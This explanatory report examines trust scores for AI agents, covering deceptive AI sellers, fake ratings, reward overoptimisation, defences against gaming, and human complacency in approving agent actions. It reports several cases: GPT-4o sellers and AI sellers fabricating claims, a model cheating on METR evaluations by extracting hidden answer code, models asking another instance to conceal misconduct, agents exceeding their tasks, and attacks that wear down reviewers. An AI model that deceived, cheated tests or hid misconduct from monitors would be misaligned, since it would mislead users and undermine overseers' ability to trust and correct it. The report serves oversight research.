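A seller that cared only about profit would have deceived buyers every time, because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings. GPT-4o was therefore more honest than its incentives required. For the same reason, the simulation can't show how well ratings restrain sellers when customers can refuse to buy.

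In another experiment, sellers could guarantee a claim of high quality by staking $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and if it was false, the seller lost the stake. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who lies under a guarantee earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest profit of $4 once p exceeds 25%.

With guarantees available, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. The sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and the buyers' total gain from $776 to $1,485. But the guarantees were optional, and goods sold just as well without them, so sellers who didn't offer one still had a financial incentive to deceive. Part of the improvement must come from how GPT-4o responded to the new rules, and another model might respond differently.

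Lei and colleagues also posted bad financial news in the sellers' message channel. After news of higher platform fees, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 per run with ratings alone and zero with guarantees. After news of an urgent debt, they averaged 9.6 and 1.0. After news of a price war, they averaged 9.8 and 8.0, but with five runs that difference could easily be chance.

### Fake raters

Outsiders can inflate a score very cheaply on ERC-8004, the blockchain registry of agents. Its feedback registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it can't detect ratings they submit from other accounts.

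Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its owner wants to raise the average to a threshold T. With a maximum rating of 100, the number of fake top ratings needed is

k = n (T − m) / (100 − T), rounded up

An agent with 4 ratings averaging 85 needs 2 fake ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent with 400 needs 200. A longer record makes the attack more expensive, but Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each of the three blockchains they studied needed only one fake rating. The median cost of posting a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum, so even 200 fake ratings would cost about 54 cents on Base. The deployed registry does not cap ratings at 100, so a single extreme rating can also ruin a rival's average.

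To estimate how common fake raters are, the researchers traced the money that first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers who shared a funding source with others, who made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, would have no ratings. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, because one company may fund accounts for many independent users. But many of the largest groups of reviewers with a shared source also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and tags, which looks automated.

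Little money depends on these ratings so far. On Base, the median agent in the study had received $0.70 in payments, but that is still 259 times the median cost of raising an agent's score above 90.

Using the median rating instead of the average would make a few fake ratings much less effective, since an attacker would have to control about half of the ratings to choose the result. It wouldn't correct the score of an agent whose ratings are already mostly fake.

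### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose agents that ask for confirmation before deleting files cause less damage, so an operator counts such requests towards the trust score. Makers then train their agents to ask about everything and users stop reading the requests, so asking no longer indicates care.

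In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned score. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. They then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models. At first both the small and large models' scores rose, but with further optimisation the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

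One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the imitation scored highest. The gain in the true score was approximately

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the model from its ordinary answers, α reflects how useful the imitation is at first, and β reflects how quickly selection exploits the imitation's errors. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values, picking the best of 6 answers improves the true score by 0.74 and picking the best of 148 improves it by 1.00, but picking the best of about 22,000 improves it by only 0.75. A maker who built thousands of variants of an agent and released the one with the highest trust score would likewise risk releasing a less trustworthy agent than if they had chosen from fewer variants.

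In June 2026, gaming distorted METR's attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

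| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR treats the same runs. METR considers none of the figures robust and believes the wording of prompts and tasks may also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A time horizon measures capability, but a trust score that counts task successes would have the same problem because it would credit the agent for every successful cheat.

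### Defences and their costs

Most defences against gaming impose some of their cost on honest agents.

| Attack | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating before exit | A deposit that the agent loses if caught | Ties up money, and somebody has to judge disputes |
| Return under a new name | A fee for each identity, or few permissions at first | Honest newcomers pay too |
| A large betrayal after many small tasks | Severity weights, or separate records for each kind of task | Somebody has to choose the weights, and each record has less evidence |
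| Tuning to known tests | Hidden audits with new cases | Takes reviewers' time and may produce false accusations |
| Fake raters | Proof of payment, or a limit on the influence of linked raters | Excludes some genuine raters |
| Training to please the scorer | Keeping the score out of training | The maker loses a way to correct the agent |

A deposit deters theft if the expected loss is larger than the gain. If a thief would keep $5,000 and the operator catches half of all thefts, the deposit has to exceed $10,000. At that rate, a million-dollar transaction would need a deposit of more than $2 million, which few makers could afford. A cap on the amount at risk is more practical, such as the credit limits that Zhang and colleagues use in AgentValve. Similarly, a $100 fee to register an identity wouldn't deter someone who planned to steal $5,000, but it might keep out a student with an honest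 agent.

Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each kind of task and giving more weight to stricter checks. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks and passed automated tests on 92% of them. Another has completed 30 security audits, and experts confirmed 85% of them. For a new audit of software that handles $10 million, their system would disregard the debugging record and rank the second agent higher. A maker then can't use many easy tasks to qualify an agent for a dangerous one. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that agents could conspire with the people who check their work. Assigning checkers at random would make this harder.

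An audit can hide its test cases, but makers need to know that audits happen if they are to be deterred. In the contract example, a 20% chance of detection is already enough to deter gaming. Auditing enough to raise it to 40% would add no needed deterrence and would double the number of false accusations, if these rise in proportion. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters gaming. In their model, an operator could also deter gaming just as well, and more cheaply, by catching fewer cheats and punishing them more severely. But a severe penalty does more harm to each honest maker who is wrongly accused, and an operator who doesn't bear that harm will tend to choose penalties that are too severe.

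#### Penalties based on complaints

In many markets nobody can check whether a seller lied. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty for a platform whose only evidence is customers' complaints. AI sellers in their study wrote product listings from real catalogues and could invent features. Even when the sellers were told to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure stayed between 63% and 80%.

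After each round, a seller's reputation falls by

c (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform forgives, and r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The parameter c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for sellers with a good reputation.

In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and the platform forgave complaint rates up to 7.5%, so an honest seller usually lost nothing. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same excess of complaints. Yang and colleagues reason that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller suggests more deception. They assumed the size of this effect rather than measuring it.

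Honest sellers kept all their sales under this new penalty, 96% under the beta score or a moving average, and 91% under a strong penalty with no forgiveness. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with each of the four models tested.

The penalty protected buyers by reducing the liars' sales, but by itself it barely changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only after the researchers added a reminder, triggered by a fall in the seller's rating, to reconsider what might have reduced its sales. When the reminder stayed in place after the first fall, fabrication dropped by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. So a penalty may fail to deter an agent that doesn't connect its losses with its own conduct. The reminder is part of the seller's software, so a maker who profits from lies could leave it out.

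The researchers then told sellers to lie as much as they could while keeping complaints within the forgiven level. A seller that did this perfectly would have misled 2.3% of buyers. The AI sellers lied too much and lost their reputations, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The beta score and the moving average contained this attack about as well. The study didn't test sellers who collude. The penalty also stops working if complaints from misled buyers become too rare to distinguish from mistaken ones.

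#### Checking the current task

Another defence is to keep checking an agent's work however good its record is. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with groups of ten agents that answered the same questions. Three agents in each group were malicious, and some behaved well at first to build a reputation.

MiniRep combines the answers of seven agents. It uses their past performance but gives less weight to an agent whose current answer looks wrong or suspicious. It also limits the total influence of agents that run on the same model, because copies of one model don't give independent answers.

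On difficult mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 61.95% correct under attack, while the best alternative averaged 54.37%. Without an attack, MiniRep led by almost the same margin, 66.75% to 59.25%, so most of its advantage seems to come from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting betrayal.

The researchers also used 100 programming tasks to test attacks by agents that had first built a reputation. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight settings, tied in two and lost in one. It won by one to three tasks, which could be chance. When nobody attacked, it did slightly worse on programming than a simple majority vote.

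MiniRep needs several agents to do the same task so that it can compare their answers, and the model each agent runs on must be known. An operator with one agent and one database would have to check each action in some other way.

#### Keeping the score out of training

Training an agent against a monitor can teach it to conceal misconduct instead of avoiding it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), because this reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. A maker who follows this policy gives up a direct way to correct misconduct the monitor finds. A maker can also easily undermine the policy by accident, since repeatedly picking the version with the best score optimises for the score even if no training run uses it.

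METR would worry more about catastrophic misconduct if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misconduct. When an agent's score improves after training, the operator should therefore retest it with a scorer that the agent's maker has never used.

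## How scores mislead the people who rely on them

The seventh premise is that operators stay alert. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong output despite contrary evidence. Complacency means no longer checking. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete remote branches, and the prompt displays a trust score of 0.98. An engineer who notices the word "remote", hesitates and then approves because of the score shows automation bias. One who approves without reading the prompt is complacent. A clearer prompt might help the first engineer but would do little for the second.

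### Why people stop checking

Complacency is partly a reasonable response to experience. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor who observes that, after months of reliable work from a system, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility for the mistake. Employees also have too much to check. Inc. Russia also reports Anthropic's estimate that even its non-technical staff would need half their working time to read everything their agents produce.

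Some prompts give even a careful reader little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without a prompt, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Adding a trust score to that prompt would reassure the user without showing them the code.

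Attackers can take advantage of tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain". It cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### How displayed verdicts change people's judgement

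The best evidence on automation bias comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters were split into ten groups of about 72, and each group saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

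| What the raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The verdict alone | Higher than unaided | No significant difference |
| The verdict and a confidence score | Higher than unaided | Lower than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower than unaided |

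Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score repeated AI errors that they would otherwise have avoided. Better calibration would not have prevented these errors, because the score was already fairly well calibrated. It was also low, at 62% or less on all these sentences, and the researchers had warned the raters that the AI could be wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

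The experiment doesn't establish that the confidence score itself reduced accuracy. The drop with the verdict and score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the verdict alone may have had a similar but slightly weaker effect.

The full display worked less well once raters had practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the full display now reduced accuracy overall, and the evidence no longer helped. A prominent score may therefore harm an experienced operator's accuracy more than a beginner's.

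Other experiments are less clear. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI stated high certainty and 5.6 when it stated low certainty, a small but reliable difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. It also cites medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI that showed its confidence than with one that didn't.

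In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's leading answers did much better on questions the AI got right, but no better on those it got wrong. People who worked on parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this pattern. Like the evidence-only display, this method helped people without giving them a verdict to follow.

AI agents can also sway specialists. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farmers. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts followed the agent in 86% of decisions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Those who had already stated a preference changed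 it 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment measures influence rather than automation bias. The influence was weaker on the final recommendation. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% of participants recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant in the study's main analysis.

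TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments from July 2026, with 3,132 participants, in which the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro let people answer "I don't know" to difficult questions. People gave that answer much less often when they had the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely weakened the effect.

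### The review loop

When operators review less because a score is high, the score can rise further without any change in the agent. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and reviewers catch every harmful action they look at. If they review everything, the behaviour log shows a harm rate of 1%. The operator sees a high score and cuts review to a random 10% of actions. If the scoring program counts unreviewed actions as clean, the logged harm rate falls to 0.1%, so the score rises and the operator cuts review again.

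The table follows the agent over three periods of 10,000 actions, with a new beta score for each.

| Share reviewed | Harmful actions | Harmful actions found | Harm rate in the log | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.9998 |

In general, if p is the true harm rate, v is the share of actions reviewed and r is the share of harmful actions that reviewers recognise,

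harm rate in the log = p × v × r

In the log, a fall in v or r looks exactly like a fall in p. Suppose review dropped from 100% to 10% while the agent's true harm rate rose from 1% to 5%. The logged harm rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%, so the agent would seem twice as safe as before. Real loops may be slower, because some unreviewed harm comes to light anyway.

Some published designs allow this. Microsoft's toolkit counts every completed task towards compliance, even if nobody has looked at it. In AWS's architecture for graduated autonomy, operators' refusals limit an agent's safety score, but agents in the top tier don't need advance approval, so operators have nothing to refuse. Only the later audit or another signal can lower those agents' scores.

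People review an agent's actions less as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so many of them are still watching. But an operator shouldn't count their reduced checking in the agent's favour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier research not to treat people's dependence on a system as evidence that it is trustworthy.

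#### Breaking the loop

The remedy is to review a random sample of actions regardless of score and calculate the harm rate from the reviewed actions only. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 10,000 actions at random and find 10 harmful ones, the estimated harm rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Cutting the sample to 100 would widen the interval but wouldn't bias the estimate towards zero.

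Most operators will want to review the actions that look most dangerous as well as a random sample, and they need to keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose a scorer flags 200 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers find that 60 of those are harmful. They also check a random tenth of the other 9,800 and find 4 harmful actions. Dividing 64 by the 1,180 reviewed actions gives 5.4%, which is far too high because flagged actions are over-represented. Since reviewers checked only a tenth of the unflagged actions, the 4 they found imply about 40 in total. The correct estimate is therefore 60 + 40 = 100 harmful actions, or 1% of the 10,000.

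Reviewing a random sample of actions helps estimate how much harm an agent does, but it prevents little of that harm. Even if reviewers check a random tenth of actions before the agent runs them, they will miss about nine tenths of the harmful ones, so dangerous kinds of action still need their own approval rule.

The estimate also depends on reviewers paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate, r, is about 70%. If they find 7 harmful actions in a random 1,000, the corrected harm rate is 0.7% / 0.7, or 1%. Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones will make the reviewers look better than they are. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks and not assigning review to anyone who benefits when the output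 is approved.

### Other misreadings of a score

A score with several digits looks more accurate than it is. If 36 of an agent's 37 logged actions were good, a dashboard might show 97.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99.5%, so the digit after the decimal point is meaningless. An operator who prefers this agent to one that scores 96.8% is choosing by chance.

People may also mistake a reliability score for evidence of good intentions. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system does its job well, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People form impressions of character from very few cues, and they do this with AI systems too. But an agent that has made 10,000 payments without an error has shown only that it can carry out payments, and it might carry out a fraudulent one just as reliably.

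Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it exceeds its authority while trying to help, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker takes control of it through planted instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. A record of ordinary work contains evidence about the first two. It may contain none about planted instructions if the agent never encountered any, or about a hidden goal if the agent never had a chance to act on it.

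An action that passes a threshold can still be harmful. If a calibrated scorer allows actions with an estimated risk below 1%, and the allowed actions have an average risk of 0.1%, about 10 in every 10,000 of them will be harmful. Anthropic notes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A safeguard that relies on people's judgement may also make them less careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve each action individually. Another first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data,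 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People in the group with rules mostly chose "ask" and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. The rules may have made people feel protected. Alternatively, the gap may have arisen because cautious people who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, which left less cautious people to answer them.

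Responsibility can also become hard to assign. An operator may say that the action's score met the threshold, while the scorer's developer may say that the operator set that threshold. A logged approval from a person doesn't settle who was responsible. In Yan's group with rules, a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, so users were nominally responsible for nearly all of them.

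People may also present an agent's reasons as their own. In the experiment with analysts that Mediafax describes, 77% later reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the AI. So when an auditor asks an operator to justify an approval, the operator may repeat the agent's reasoning without saying where it came from. The auditor would get better evidence from a record of what the operator saw, who chose the threshold and who could have refused.

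### Whether people do better without a score

Scores can still be worth using despite these dangers, because unaided people may do worse. On the full set of sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Dividing the work between the AI and people gave the best result. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the rest, which gave 89.3% accuracy. When those raters also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The confidence score was useful for deciding which cases to give to people, who judged them best without seeing it.

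#### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 study supports the same point for AI agents. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous permission prompt. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured, and the commands did not run even if approved. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers blocked and how many only auto mode blocked, and the other figures in the table follow from these counts.

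| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed commands alongside auto mode and behaved the same way, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a second check mattered most. Auto mode may have missed the commands whose danger was least obvious, which people would also find hard to spot.

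The testers' refusal rate fell over a session from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with growing complacency. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the rate had reached 97%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful, because the users, the agent and the requests all changed in those months. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably concern design rather than danger, but they show that the same people don't approve everything by reflex. Operators might make better use of users' attention by asking them fewer,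 larger questions.

The study is limited evidence because its setting was artificial and Anthropic has an interest in selling auto mode. The announcement also gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, so we don't know how many harmless commands each would have blocked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on dangerous systems may prefer to approve actions by hand. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in all sessions.

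#### When people do better

People in Yan's experiment were much more vigilant than Anthropic's testers. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. They made only 18 decisions, all presented in plain language, so they had little time to become complacent. More than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave them frequent reasons for doubt. The actions were also less dangerous. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had asked for it.

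In a third group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones, to the participant. These participants had fewer prompts to read, and most of those prompts deserved a refusal, yet they blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. The difference from 59.6% may be chance, but the filter clearly didn't make people much more careful with the remaining prompts.

Whether a scorer improves on human review depends on how good each is at the task. Suppose a careful engineer working alone would miss 40% of dangerous actions, and a scorer misses 11%, as auto mode did with the testers' commands. If she relies on the scorer and stops checking, 11% get through. If she keeps checking and her errors are independent of the scorer's, only 4.4% do. She is better off with the scorer even if she stops checking, but she loses the benefit of her own review.

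The result reverses when the scorer is weak. In the independent test of auto mode on requests with unclear limits, the whole system missed 81% of unauthorised actions. An engineer who stopped checking here would let through about twice as many as if she reviewed the actions herself. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it cannot simply replace such review on high-stakes infrastructure.

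### What people do when they see a trust score

Anthropic's study compared a classifier with testers who worked without auto mode and saw no score, so it can't show whether a reassuring score would have lowered the testers' 13.6% or a warning would have raised it. Yan didn't show anyone a score either. The fact-checking experiments did show scores to raters, but those raters weren't supervising an agent that could delete their files.

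A direct test would randomly assign testers to see permission prompts alone, prompts with an accurate score, or prompts with a score that was wrongly high on the dangerous command. If the last group refused fewer dangerous commands than the group without scores, the difference would measure automation bias. The study would need about 480 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 13.6% to 8%. It would also have to record how often testers refused harmless commands, because a score that made people refuse everything would otherwise look protective.

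A single session couldn't show whether people learn to correct for a misleading score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied a simple version of this question by having participants repeatedly predict whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. To adjust to a biased score, people have to notice many cases in which it was wrong. An operator seldom gets that chance, because the log records most unreviewed harmful actions as successes.
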